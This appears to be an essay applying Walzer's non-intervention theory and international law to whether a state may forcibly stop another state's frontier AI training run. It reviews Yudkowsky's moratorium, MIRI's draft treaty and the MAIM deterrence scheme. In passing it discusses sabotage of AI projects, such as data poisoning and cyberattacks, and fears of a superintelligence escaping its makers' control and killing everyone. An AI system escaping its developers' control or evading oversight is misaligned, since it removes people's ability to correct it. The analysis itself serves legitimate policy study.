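# May a State Forcibly Stop Another State's Frontier AI Training Run? Walzer's Intervention Conditions and the Responsibility to Protect

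## The rule against intervention and what stopping a training run would involve

The non-intervention rule forbids states to coerce one another in matters that each may decide for itself. It is a rule of both morality and international law. Most debate about its limits has concerned civil wars and massacres, for example whether an outside army may help a rebellion or stop a government from killing its own people. A government might also consider intervening if it came to regard an artificial intelligence (AI) system under development abroad as a grave danger. A forcible halt would mean acting without the other state's consent to destroy or seize the computers involved, or to disable them through a cyber operation with comparable effects. Whether any state may do this depends on what the non-intervention rule protects and when it allows exceptions.

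Much modern argument about the rule starts from the American political philosopher Michael Walzer. In *Just and Unjust Wars*, Walzer (1977) defends a strong presumption against crossing borders by force, with three exceptions. The later doctrine of the responsibility to protect (R2P) also addresses when outsiders may intervene. It allows them to act through the United Nations when a state manifestly fails to protect its population from mass atrocities.

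### What the rule protects

Walzer derives the two rights that lawyers ascribe to states, territorial integrity and political sovereignty, from the rights of individual men and women, so he does not hold that states matter for their own sake. People who live together over a long time develop a common life, which the state claims to guard against outsiders. Where no common life exists, or where the state fails to defend it, the state's own defence may have no moral justification. These rights have little to do with ownership, just as a man has rights against intruders in a home he does not own. On Walzer's account, the loyalties of the people of Alsace and Lorraine, which Germany took from France after the war of 1870, should likewise have settled which country they belonged to.

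Walzer builds from this what he calls the legalist paradigm, which pictures international society as a town under law, with states as its citizens. Any use or imminent threat of force against a state's territory or independence is aggression, the only crime that states can commit against each other. Aggression entitles the victim to fight back, other states to join the defence, and the defenders to punish the aggressor afterwards. Nothing else justifies war, so no state may attack another over its religion, politics or domestic injustices. Walzer admits that international society has no police, but he thinks this makes aggression more serious, because every breach threatens the whole arrangement.

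On the unrevised paradigm, a state that bombs a foreign company's computers to stop a training run is the aggressor, because it has crossed a border and attacked, while a company training an AI system inside its own country has done neither. The state that was attacked may resist by force and call on others for help. The small scale of the attack makes little difference. Walzer remarks on the "strange poverty" of a legal vocabulary that uses the same word, aggression, for seizing a piece of land and conquering a whole country, but he sees a reason for it: force between states, unlike a blow between persons, always puts lives at risk, and all aggression justifies forceful resistance.

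The English philosopher John Stuart Mill made an earlier case for leaving foreign governments alone in *A Few Words on Non-Intervention* (1859). He argues that, as a general rule, a free country may not help another people overthrow its native rulers. The only real test of a people's fitness for free institutions, he thinks, is whether enough of them will "brave labour and danger" to get them. A people unwilling to do so will soon lose any liberty foreigners hand them to some general or faction at home, while the struggle itself teaches a willing people to value what they win. Mill hedged the rule and confined it to what he called civilized peoples, a restriction that Walzer rejects. Walzer also takes the argument to be more than a prediction about results. He reads Mill as holding that only the members of a community can win political freedom, because of what that freedom is.

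Little of Mill's argument applies directly to AI. Most of it concerns how nations learn to be free, while a state that halts a foreign training run means to protect itself or people in general. Mill does mention the claim that one country might impose institutions on another for the security of its neighbours, and he allows a state to start a war to avert "an obviously impending wrong" from itself.

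Walzer (1980) defends the rule more generally in *The Moral Standing of States*, replying to four critics who complained that his book shelters tyrants by ranking the rights of states above those of individuals. He argues that a government can be illegitimate at home and still have a claim against foreign intervention. Its own citizens may rebel, but foreigners know too little of the country's history and loyalties to judge for them, and so must presume a certain "fit" between the community and its government unless the lack of it is radically apparent. Foreigners may criticise the government freely, but their criticism does not justify going to war.

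Walzer thinks intervention can be wrong even without bloodshed. He imagines a repressive but authentically Algerian regime, and a Swedish government with a chemical that, if put into Algeria's water supply, would turn every Algerian into a social democrat and leave no sense of loss. Walzer prefers Swedish politics to that regime, but he insists that the Swedes must not use the chemical, because the political life it would wipe out has value for the Algerians who live it. The example bears on AI because a cyber operation might stop a training run without hurting anyone, and if Walzer is right, that would not by itself make the operation permissible.

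Still, the comparison is loose, because the chemical would change a people's whole politics, while a forcible halt would end one project and leave the constitution intact. The presumption of fit is a reason to respect how a people arranges its own affairs, but a much weaker reason to tolerate dangers that the people, or a company operating with its government's permission, imposes on everyone else. Much of the dispute about AI is about whether a training run is a domestic affair in this sense.

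David Luban, one of Walzer's four critics, counts a war as just when it is proportionate and defends socially basic human rights, such as security and subsistence. This rule puts the people in danger ahead of the border, so it would apply more easily to a hazardous AI project if the evidence of the hazard were good. Walzer objects that, in practice, it would give the licence to intervene to the officials of foreign states. Charles Beitz, another of the four, identifies collective self-determination in *The Moral Standing of States Revisited* as the central value in Walzer's view. Doyle (2009) concludes in *A Few Words On Mill, Walzer, And Nonintervention* that the case for intervention should extend beyond the three situations Walzer explored.

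Walzer's three exceptions are narrow. When a distinct community inside a state is already fighting a large-scale war for independence, outsiders may help it. When a foreign power has entered a civil war on one side, another power may enter on the other side to offset it (counter-intervention). When a government massacres or enslaves people under its rule, outsiders may use force to stop it (humanitarian intervention). In each case, Walzer places a heavier burden of proof on the intervening state than on a state that pleads self-defence.

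### The law in outline

International law has a similar rule. Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter prohibits states from threatening or using force against one another. *Attacking Big Data*, written by the American law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen for the Lieber Institute, examines whether the United States could lawfully sabotage Chinese AI development and lists the exceptions to this prohibition. The UN Security Council may authorise force. Under Article 51, a state may defend itself against an actual or imminent armed attack if its response is necessary and proportionate. Consent takes an act outside the prohibition, so foreign states could help a government shut down a dangerous project on its own soil, at its invitation, without breaching Article 2(4).

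A separate rule covers coercion that falls short of force. The International Court of Justice has described intervention as unlawful when it is coercive and targets matters that a state may decide freely, known as its *domaine réservé*. Ordinary pressure and persuasion do not meet that description. An operation that dictates another state's choices on these matters, or takes away its control over them, may meet it even if the operation causes no damage.

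Corn and Jensen conclude that China's AI development is extremely unlikely to amount to an imminent armed attack on the United States, which rules out force in self-defence. They also think that much cyber sabotage would not count as force, and that some carefully designed operations might not count as coercive intervention either. This does little to justify a forcible halt, because their main example is data poisoning, the corruption of a model's training data, and they accept that sabotage with graver effects can amount to force. Many lawyers say that Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, did so, although Corn and Jensen know of no state that has asserted it. Their finding on self-defence is more relevant, but it concerns the fear of losing a technological race. They do not consider a system that escapes its makers' control.

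### What a training run consists of

A frontier training run is the weeks or months of computation, in one or more large data centres, that produce a model at or beyond the current limit of capability. The model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, which determine how it turns an input into an output. The weights start more or less random. The chips pass text and other data through the model, measure the error in its predictions, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce that error, repeating the process an enormous number of times. Later stages reward the model for completing tasks, but they also use computation to adjust the weights.

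Developers prefer to pack the chips closely together because they must constantly exchange results, so the hardware for a training run forms a large physical installation. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the leading system of March 2025, Colossus, used 200,000 AI chips that cost about $7 billion and required 300 megawatts (MW) of power, as much as 250,000 households use. Hardware on that scale fails often, so engineers periodically save the model's state as a checkpoint, and after a breakdown the run resumes from the latest one.

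Checkpoints weaken the effect of a forcible halt. An attack on the site destroys machines and delays the run, but if a copy of the latest checkpoint survives elsewhere, the developer can resume training from it wherever enough chips are free. The attack destroys the work as well only if no such copy survives, and the attacker will seldom know whether one does.

Deployment, the use of a trained model, is even harder to stop than training. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up about two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Running one copy needs only a small fraction of the hardware that trained the model, and copies can run at the same time in many buildings and in several countries. If the developer has published the weights, people outside its control have copies too. A state that wanted to halt deployment would therefore have to reach every copy, or most of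 the chips able to run one, and would probably have to act on the territory of states that had no part in making the model. Stopping training would take less force, but the state would have to act before the model had done any harm.

The difference is less clear in practice. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI infrastructure, notes that the same data centres may be used to experiment on, train and deploy models. A strike on a training run could also cut off hospitals, firms and private users who depend on an older model running in the same data centre.

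### Where frontier computing takes place

Most frontier AI training takes place in the United States. In Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the three largest sites operating in November 2026 are all American: New Carlisle in Indiana, which Amazon runs for the AI company Anthropic, at about 1,037 MW; Colossus 2 in Tennessee, at about 946 MW; and OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene, Texas, at about 824 MW. Another Epoch AI page puts Colossus 2 at 1,246 MW, which would make it the largest. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. Computing capacity has grown even faster than power. As of June 2026, Epoch AI found that the record computing capacity for a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024.

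China is a distant second. One of its largest sites is Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that it has 170 MW of power and the computing capacity of about 81,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a common unit. That is 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The gap in electrical power is smaller, because Huawei's chips do less computing per unit of electricity. Buildings at Horinger have taken about two years on average from the start of shell construction to nearly full operation, so replacing a destroyed one might take roughly as long.

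But a single site doesn't show how much compute a whole country has. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reports one estimate of China's total based on chip supply and another based on demand, and both come to about 2.7 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents. Its author says the demand estimate involves a lot of guesswork. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected that the largest training run two years later could use around 2.5 million. If both figures are roughly right, a run of that size would take up almost all of China's current compute, while American companies could attempt one and still have capacity left over.

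These figures come largely from satellite images, building permits and company statements. Such evidence shows fairly well how much computing a site can do, but not whether its chips are training a model, or which one. Epoch AI's data also cover only an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing, across 86 sites, so a site's absence from the list is weak evidence that it doesn't exist.

### Degrees of coercion

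The mildest way for a government to try to stop a foreign training run is to withhold what the run needs. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which favours keeping the restrictions, estimates that sales of three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Such restrictions can slow a rival by years without military force. Walzer says that he does not mean to rule out every use of diplomatic and economic pressure, though he concedes that the line is hard to draw. On most ways of drawing it, a state may refuse to sell its own goods but may not stop other countries' ships to enforce an embargo, because that already involves force.

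Cyber sabotage ranges from corrupting data, which may set a project back by some weeks, to wrecking equipment as thoroughly as an explosion would. It amounts to a forcible halt only at the destructive end of that range. If lesser operations breach any rule, it is the ban on coercive intervention.

Seizure means taking the machines or gaining control of them. A navy might seize a shipment of chips at sea with little violence, but seizing a data centre in a state that resists requires troops on its soil, which begins to look like an invasion even if nobody dies. A strike destroys the site from outside. It is quicker and needs no occupation, but it is irreversible and likely to kill people who work there.

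Under the legalist paradigm, the last two are both aggression. In the preface to the 2006 edition of his book, however, Walzer calls for a theory of *jus ad vim*, the just use of force short of war, that is more permissive than the theory of war. His example is the containment of Iraq between 1991 and 2003 by embargo, weapons inspections and no-fly zones. He grants that stopping ships and bombing radar stations are legally acts of war, but thinks them much easier to justify than a full-scale attack because they do not bring war's unpredictable and often catastrophic consequences. He even allows that such force may be preventive.

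This passage is the most useful one in Walzer for defending a single, limited strike on a data centre, but it offers only limited support. Walzer has in mind a brutal regime that has already acted aggressively or murderously and may do so again, which poorly describes a state whose offence is permitting a risky experiment. His permission also assumes that force short of war will not escalate into war. That is doubtful here, because the biggest sites are in the United States, with China a distant second, and both countries have nuclear weapons.

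## Who has proposed stopping foreign AI projects by force, and on what grounds

Since 2023 a few American writers and research groups have argued that states should be ready to attack foreign AI projects, or have predicted that states will attack them. They give four kinds of reasons: the attacker would be defending itself, the threat of attack would deter rivals from starting, a ban on dangerous AI needs enforcement, and a rival must not gain a decisive lead. Some of the writers are motivated by fear of a system that nobody controls and that kills everyone, including its makers. Others fear the power that a system would give to makers who can control it.

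### Enforcing a worldwide ban

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the best-known proposal in TIME magazine in March 2023. He expects that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would kill everyone if people built it with anything like present methods. He therefore called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exemption for governments or armed forces. If intelligence agencies found a country outside the agreement building a large cluster of chips, he wrote, other states should fear war less than a breach of the moratorium and be willing to bomb the "rogue" data centre.

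Yudkowsky also wrote that nuclear powers should accept some risk of nuclear war if that was what it took to prevent large training runs. Many readers took this as a call for nuclear strikes. He replied that conventional weapons can destroy a data centre, and that the risk he meant was retaliation by a nuclear-armed owner. This answers the charge that he wanted to start a nuclear war, but under his proposal, states would still attack a nuclear power if necessary, knowing that it might retaliate with nuclear weapons.

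The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, defends the same policy. Its *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* describes AI development as a race to suicide rather than to military dominance, so leaders who understand this will want the ban to hold. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a coalition of major powers should warn any leader who doesn't understand it that the coalition would treat any attempt at superintelligence as a threat to its members' lives and respond in self-defence. If that leader's state continues anyway, the signatories may have to use force and accept a war if the conflict escalates. Yudkowsky and Soares think that if any cause can justify this, saving the human race does.

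The argument combines treaty enforcement with self-defence, but the two grounds do not always both apply. If a state signs a ban and then breaks it, the others can say that they are holding it to its promise. Against a state that never signed, the signatories can point only to the danger itself, unless a treaty can somehow bind outsiders. A government determined to build superintelligence is the least likely to sign, so the proposal relies most heavily on self-defence in the most important cases.

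### The terms of Article XII

The most detailed rules for using force are in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), drafted by staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Under the agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition to restrict AI training everywhere. Training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps that chips perform, would be prohibited, and runs above 10²² FLOP would be supervised. Article XII authorises "Protective Actions" against anyone who tries to build superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The article's opening paragraph differs only slightly from Article XII of an earlier draft treaty that accompanied the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone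 Dies*.

That paragraph appeals to self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter, on the grounds that developing superintelligence anywhere on earth would threaten every party and that the scale and speed of the danger may require pre-emptive action. Pre-emption normally means using force against an imminent attack, while prevention means using force against a danger that may arise later. Stopping a training run that has just begun looks more like prevention, and it is doubtful that Article 51 covers that.

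Under the next paragraph, a party can act only if it has credible evidence that a state or other actor is conducting activities aimed at developing or deploying superintelligence, or "imminently intends" to do so. The law of self-defence requires an imminent attack, whereas under this test a government could act because someone was about to start a training run, however long the finished system might take to hurt anyone.

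It also would not have to show what the developers were trying to build, because Article II treats unauthorised AI development that exceeds the training limits as aimed at superintelligence. The test is the amount of computation, which outsiders can at least estimate, rather than the developers' purpose, which outsiders can seldom determine. But the limit is low. By Scher and colleagues' own figures, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, so under the agreement anyone who repeated either run without permission would count as trying to build a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows at what scale the danger begins and because better algorithms get more capability from the same computation every year. This is a fair reason for a cautious ban but a much weaker one for bombing another country.

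Article XII covers parties and non-parties alike, so a state cannot avoid the test by staying out of the agreement or by leaving it. A party that withdraws must give twelve months' notice, remove its large chip clusters or make them permanently inoperable, and accept that it remains a possible target afterwards. The cited precedent is North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and still came under UN sanctions after its 2006 nuclear test.

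Protective Actions must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in emergencies and "time-sensitive situations", a party must first try other measures, such as trade restrictions, asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It does not have to wait for the Council's permission. Almost any run at a large site could count as time-sensitive, which would leave this requirement with little effect. At the speed that the draft assigns to an H100 chip, a site with the 81,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates for Huawei's Horinger data centre could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about three and a half hours. Even at half that speed, it would finish within a working day. By contrast, the draft's procedure for disputes between parties gives an accused state 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself.

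The permitted means range from cyber sabotage and the seizure of chip clusters to military strikes on hardware. The rules cover any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, so possible targets include installations far smaller than a frontier data centre. Parties must limit harm to civilians and essential services "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements", which is a loose standard because the buildings attacked often have other users.

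The limits on aims are stricter. A party may not use a Protective Action as a pretext for gaining territory or resources, changing a regime or pursuing broader military objectives, and it may not occupy the target permanently. At the outset, or as soon as security permits, it must publish a statement explaining the protective purpose, identifying the activities and assets under attack, and committing it to stop under stated conditions. The action ends when the coalition certifies that the dangerous activities have ceased, when the hardware is verifiably surrendered or destroyed, or when the acting state itself decides that the threat is over. These terms address an old worry about intervention, that a state will use a limited and respectable purpose as cover for conquest. They would also give everyone else a public standard for judging the state's conduct.

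Any single party may decide to act, and the coalition's Executive Council reviews the action only afterwards. If the Council finds that the action was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly aimed, it can require more monitoring, demand that the offender give up AI hardware, or call for sanctions. But the Council at first consists of only the United States and China, and the draft requires consensus for its proactive decisions, so it apparently could not condemn an American or Chinese strike unless the state that carried it out agreed.

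The parties also promise not to retaliate against an action that meets these conditions and not to regard it as aggression. Between parties, this promise works as advance consent, which matters morally because each has accepted some risk of attack in return for protection from everyone else's projects. A non-party has given no such consent, so under Walzer's legalist paradigm a strike on its territory remains aggression, regardless of what the parties have agreed.

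Abecassis, who co-wrote the draft, sees a defensive military coalition as a key way to understand the agreement, and points to former enemies who joined forces against an urgent common threat. The comparison fits the coalition's members better than their target. Defensive alliances normally face a state that might attack them, but according to the commentary on Article XII, some of those facing force will mistakenly believe that superintelligence would do good.

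### The precedents behind the draft

Scher and colleagues say that states will act for their own security regardless of precedent, but they offer several precedents. The Security Council can act under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, and it imposed sanctions on Iran several times over its nuclear programme. The United States and Israel reportedly worked together on Stuxnet. In June 2025 Israel bombed Iranian nuclear facilities, and nine days later American aircraft did the same, partly to disable the enrichment plant at Fordow. In the 1990s UN inspectors oversaw the destruction of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, and Iraq's failure to comply eventually led to Operation Desert Fox, a bombing campaign in 1998.

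The list mixes actions the Security Council has authorised with actions states have taken without its authorisation. Chapter VII is good authority for action by the Council but offers little guidance on what one state may do alone, and sanctions involve no attack. The inspections in Iraq came after it had committed aggression by invading Kuwait. Stuxnet and the strikes of June 2025 come closest to a forcible halt, because they hit a programme before it had produced a weapon. They show that powerful states sometimes do such things, which is weak evidence that they are entitled to. Every case on the list also concerns weapons that a hostile government would have controlled, whereas the main worry behind the proposal is that nobody would control a superintelligence.

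### Deterrence between rivals

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang of the data company Scale AI published *Superintelligence Strategy*, which defends the threat of sabotage in the absence of any treaty. The paper describes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which a state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They modelled the name on mutual assured destruction, in which neither of two nuclear powers dares to attack because the other would destroy it in return.

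The sabotage would escalate in steps. Rivals would begin with espionage to learn what a project is doing. They might then covertly interfere with it so that the training fails or produces a poor model, and after that launch open cyberattacks. Physical strikes on data centres would come next, though Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think these will probably be unnecessary. The last step would be wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI.

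The three authors present MAIM partly as a description of the current situation, since AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, restates their argument as a forecast: great powers will fear for their security and survival if a rival alone develops superintelligence, and will therefore stop the rival by force. Such a forecast may be correct without giving anyone permission to act on it, as Root (2026) shows in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper for the RAND Corporation. Root models the United States and China as players in a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each side does better by acting against the other whatever the other does. In a single round both sides choose sabotage, although both would do better by cooperating, which would bring the highest economic growth.

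Deterrence depends on the other grounds for force. The Charter bans threats of force as well as its use, and the International Court of Justice held in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons that a threat is unlawful if carrying it out would be. A state that threatens to bomb a training run therefore still has to explain why it would be entitled to carry out the threat. The comparison with nuclear deterrence doesn't explain this, because a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state threatens another that has attacked nobody. The threatening state is left to claim self-defence against a future danger.

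Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied to critics of the scheme in a September 2025 article. They defended deterrence largely by comparing it with the alternatives, and focused on deterring attempts to automate AI research, in which AI systems would design their own successors. Rivals could watch for such attempts before a superintelligence exists. But sabotage at that stage would come further from any actual harm, which makes it harder to justify as self-defence.

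If MAIM allows states to sabotage any project that threatens to give a rival dominance, it also allows China to sabotage American projects. These would be the most obvious targets because they are the largest. Anyone who finds that unacceptable is relying on more than deterrence, perhaps on a belief that American dominance would be safer or more just than Chinese dominance.

### Keeping a rival from getting ahead

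Fear of a rival's success is plainest in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official, for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Stokes assumes, for the sake of analysis, that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs a wide variety of tasks at a human level, exists or is imminent, and considers how it would affect competition between the United States and China. He recommends, among other things, a scenario exercise to explore when and how Washington might step in to prevent China from building AGI. The executive summary, which lists the recommendations, does not mention military strikes.

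Stokes does discuss strikes elsewhere in the report, as an option the United States might consider alongside diplomacy, espionage and cyberattack. These include strikes before China has AGI. He says that conventional munitions could destroy a data centre, but that bombing one would cross a major threshold in relations between the two countries and might lead to general war.

Press accounts left out much of this caution. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) presented the report as a call for the United States to prepare drills, up to and including strikes. The article quotes a passage on how a "laggard state" might sabotage the leader's systems, but the passage describes this option without recommending it. The machine-written summary in OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026) presented the options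 as a proposal. A week later, TechRadar's headline, *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* (2026), was worded as an instruction and attributed to Stokes.

Even so, recommending an exercise on when to intervene implies that some Chinese advance might warrant intervention. At an online event in September, Stokes urged American agencies, including the Department of Defense, to start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify intervention. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, called it "the height of recklessness" to strike data centres because of how China might use them in future.

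The report itself contains a good argument against using force on this ground. CNAS finds that AGI would not automatically give either country geopolitical dominance. The country that had it would still need to turn it into wealth, military strength or influence, without using more resources than the result was worth, and might fail. If so, a state that destroys a rival's AGI project is using force to prevent a loss of position that may never happen and that it might still resist through ordinary competition.

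### Extinction, dominance and the missing humanitarian argument

One way to tell the two fears apart is to ask whether a state that wants to stop a foreign project would also stop its own. None of these writers proposes this test, but their answers are clear from their plans. Yudkowsky's moratorium would bind every government. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would end the United States' lead in AI. Stokes instead advises the United States to balance its own near-term and long-term bets on AI, and to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China gets it first. A government that follows this advice objects more to China having AGI than to AGI itself. MAIM falls between these positions because it responds both to the fear that a state racing for dominance will lose control of its AI and to the fear that it will keep control and overpower its rivals.

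Only the fear of extinction resembles a humanitarian ground. If an uncontrolled system would kill everyone, stopping it would also save the citizens of the state under attack. A government that attacks because it fears falling behind is protecting its own security and influence, and the people of the other country may gain nothing and lose a useful technology. CNAS does discuss misalignment, in which an AI pursues aims its makers did not intend, but as one of five ways AGI could alter the balance of power.

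Writers who fear extinction disagree about how likely it is. Yudkowsky and Soares say that building superintelligence with anything like present knowledge would be suicide. Scher and colleagues are also pessimistic, but argue that a 10% chance would be enough to justify the agreement they propose. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents at leading AI conferences gave at least that probability to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. A 10% chance of killing everyone is a terrible risk to impose on the world, but it differs from a massacre that rescuers can see happening.

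None of the justifications above rests on secession, counter-intervention, humanitarian rescue or R2P. Scher and colleagues come closest in a footnote, where they suggest that states explore extending the concept of crimes against humanity to researchers who deliberately seek to develop superintelligence at the expense of the people of Earth. R2P covers crimes against humanity, so this extension might one day bring such research under the doctrine. But the footnote appears in a discussion of criminal penalties for individuals, and Scher and colleagues do not offer the crime there as a reason for invading or bombing a state. They justify force as self-defence, presumably because the Charter recognises a state's right to defend itself but no comparable right to rescue foreigners.

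So there is no existing humanitarian case for a forcible halt to assess. Anyone making one would have to draw on Walzer's exceptions or R2P and argue only from the danger to people in general, because a rival's growing power is not sufficient under any of those criteria. Walzer's exception for counter-intervention requires that another power has already intervened in a foreign civil war, so MAIM resembles it only superficially, in that one power acts to cancel another's advantage.

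## Secession and counter-intervention as grounds for a halt

Walzer's first two exceptions to the non-intervention rule concern secession and civil war. He bases both on the same value as the rule, a community's freedom to settle its own affairs, so they are a good test of whether that value could ever support forcibly halting a training run. He takes this idea from Mill, who did not regard the two cases as exceptions. Mill thought the deeper principle was to uphold the autonomy of communities, which usually means staying out and occasionally means sending troops. Walzer agrees that this version is more exact but thinks it very dangerous, because states so often claim to defend other people's autonomy for reasons of their own. He therefore keeps the rule against crossing borders and the heavy burden of proof on any state that crosses one.

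To justify halting a training run on either ground, a government would have to name a community that the halt would help to govern itself. The danger the AI might pose to everyone else would not count toward either justification.

### The secession test and Hungary in 1848–49

In his 1980 reply to critics, Walzer explains why helping a distinct community already at war for its independence is not aggression. There is no longer a fit between that community and the government for foreigners to respect, and foreigners can assume that the community won't resist an army that comes to support it.

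Any group of politicians can invoke self-determination, and foreigners cannot tell whether the group speaks for a people until it has rallied one and made some headway in fighting the government. Paradela-López and Jima-González (2020), in *Michael Walzer’s Humanitarian Intervention Theory Applied to Multisided Conflicts*, say outsiders should look for a sustained military struggle and signs of a separate community, such as its own language, culture and institutions. They give the Spanish colonies in Latin America as examples.

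Hungary is Walzer's main case. It was formally an independent kingdom within the Habsburg Empire, with its own Diet, but Vienna ruled it. When the authorities in Vienna collapsed in March 1848, liberal nationalists in Budapest formed a government and demanded home rule inside the Empire. Vienna agreed at first, but the two sides then quarrelled over tax revenue and command of the army. Once the imperial authorities had recovered control of Vienna, they sent an army into Hungary. The Hungarians defeated it, took over much of the country, and in April 1849 proclaimed a republic under Lajos Kossuth. That summer the Austrian emperor asked Tsar Nicholas I for help, and a Russian army invaded and ended the revolution.

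The Hungarians met the test only gradually. In the spring of 1848 they were not yet secessionists and had proved nothing on the battlefield. Walzer thinks that after their victories Britain could easily have justified recognising their government, which was all they were asking for. Lord Palmerston, the British foreign secretary, refused, saying that Britain knew of Hungary only as a part of the Austrian Empire. It is less clear whether Britain could also have justified fighting Austria on Hungary's behalf. Mill doubted it, and would have had Britain act only once Russia had joined in. Walzer thinks Mill's argument also covers a small nation that has mobilised successfully but is slowly losing an unequal war against a colonial power, even if no third state has taken part.

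Old Hungary had many Slavic inhabitants, and when Croats and Slovenes made their own national claims, Budapest was apparently no friendlier to them than Vienna was to the Hungarians. Walzer sets this aside, though it would trouble anyone applying the test today. He does consider the danger to third parties. Palmerston feared that an Austrian defeat would shatter the peace of Europe, and Walzer says that if Palmerston was right, a British intervention would have been unjust, however noble the Hungarian cause. For the same reason, he thinks an American threat of atomic war in 1956, when Soviet troops put down another Hungarian revolution, would have been morally irresponsible. Walzer concedes that clean cases, with a single united people, an unmistakably foreign ruler and no risk of general war, are now hypothetical.

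### Communities that a halt might help

Walzer's secession exception does not support its most ambitious application to AI, which treats humanity as the oppressed community and the developers as its foreign rulers. Most people on earth have no say in an American or Chinese training run and never agreed to the risk, but humanity is not a community inside one state's borders that wants to leave, and it has no army in the field. People who campaign against AI inside the state developing it do not qualify either. They may be numerous, and they may be right, but they are citizens who disagree with their government, and the exception does not let foreigners join that kind of dispute. Walzer accepts that it leaves domestic tyrants safe from intervention, so a democratic government that permits a hazardous experiment is surely at least as safe.

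A rebelling region that contains the data centre is a better candidate. Suppose a people with its own language and institutions has fought the central government for two years and controls much of its territory, which includes a frontier data centre that a company built before the war. Foreign powers may then help the rebels. What they may do about the training run depends on who holds the site and what the machines are for.

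If the rebels hold the site, they can shut it down themselves or ask foreigners to do so. They may well prefer to keep it, since a poor new state would have good reason to use or rent out such a valuable asset. A foreign power that destroyed it against their wishes would be attacking the people it claimed to be helping.

If the government still holds the site and uses it in the war, for example to analyse drone footage or plan supply routes, disabling it would help the rebels much as disabling an arms factory would. But that help would come from stopping models already in use. Halting the training of a new model would affect the war only if the government meant to use the model there and could finish it before the fighting ended. If the site has nothing to do with the war, bombing it would not help the rebels win independence, and the rebellion would be a pretext for the attack.

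Walzer discusses a similar difficulty in a footnote on Katanga, the mineral-rich province that tried to break away from the Congo in the early 1960s. A seceding region may take fuel or minerals that the larger country badly needs, which is a reason to scrutinise the motives of any foreign state that supports it. He thought Katanga lacked a genuine national movement able to fight on its own. Where one exists, he is inclined to support secession and to treat the resources as a further question of fair distribution between countries. On this view, a data centre neither strengthens nor defeats the region's claim to independence. But a foreign government that feared the training run would have a strong motive to find, fund or invent a separatist movement around it, so the requirement that rebels first prove themselves without foreign troops is a useful safeguard.

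No large site in operation comes close to meeting these conditions. The biggest American ones are in Indiana, Tennessee and Texas, where there is no war of independence. Huawei's data centre at Horinger is in Inner Mongolia, whose Mongol minority has its own language and history but no army fighting Beijing.

The other serious candidate is a people whom a government holds down with AI. Cameras might recognise every face, models might read every message, and software might pick out likely organisers before they act. Such a people may be as distinct as the Hungarians were, but it must show itself by fighting, and the better the repression works, the less fighting there will be. Walzer says that Mill's argument does not cover inarticulate and unrepresented peoples, fledgling movements, or risings that a government quickly suppresses. Under ordinary policing this is a drawback of caution, but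 a people that fails once may try again. Under very effective automated policing it might never get the chance, and foreigners would mistake the absence of revolt for consent.

Other evidence, such as an earlier revolt, a government in exile or the results of the last free election, could only partly replace the struggle. It might show foreigners that a community exists, but for Walzer the struggle also shows that the members are ready and able to determine the conditions of their own existence, which an old election result can't establish. Accepting such evidence would also let any government claim that a quiet country had been silenced. Walzer had worried that his theory might be too permissive towards secessionists and their foreign supporters before his critics accused him of the opposite fault, sheltering tyrants.

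The claim is much stronger if the people rose, held territory for a time, and are now losing because the government has automated its counter-insurgency. They then resemble the small nation in an unequal war, and outside powers could help them, perhaps by disabling the systems the government is using against them. Those systems are deployed models that probably run in many police and army buildings, so destroying a frontier training site might not even interrupt them. If the repression amounts to massacre or enslavement, a foreign government can plead humanitarian intervention without showing that anyone is seceding.

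### The counter-intervention test and Vietnam

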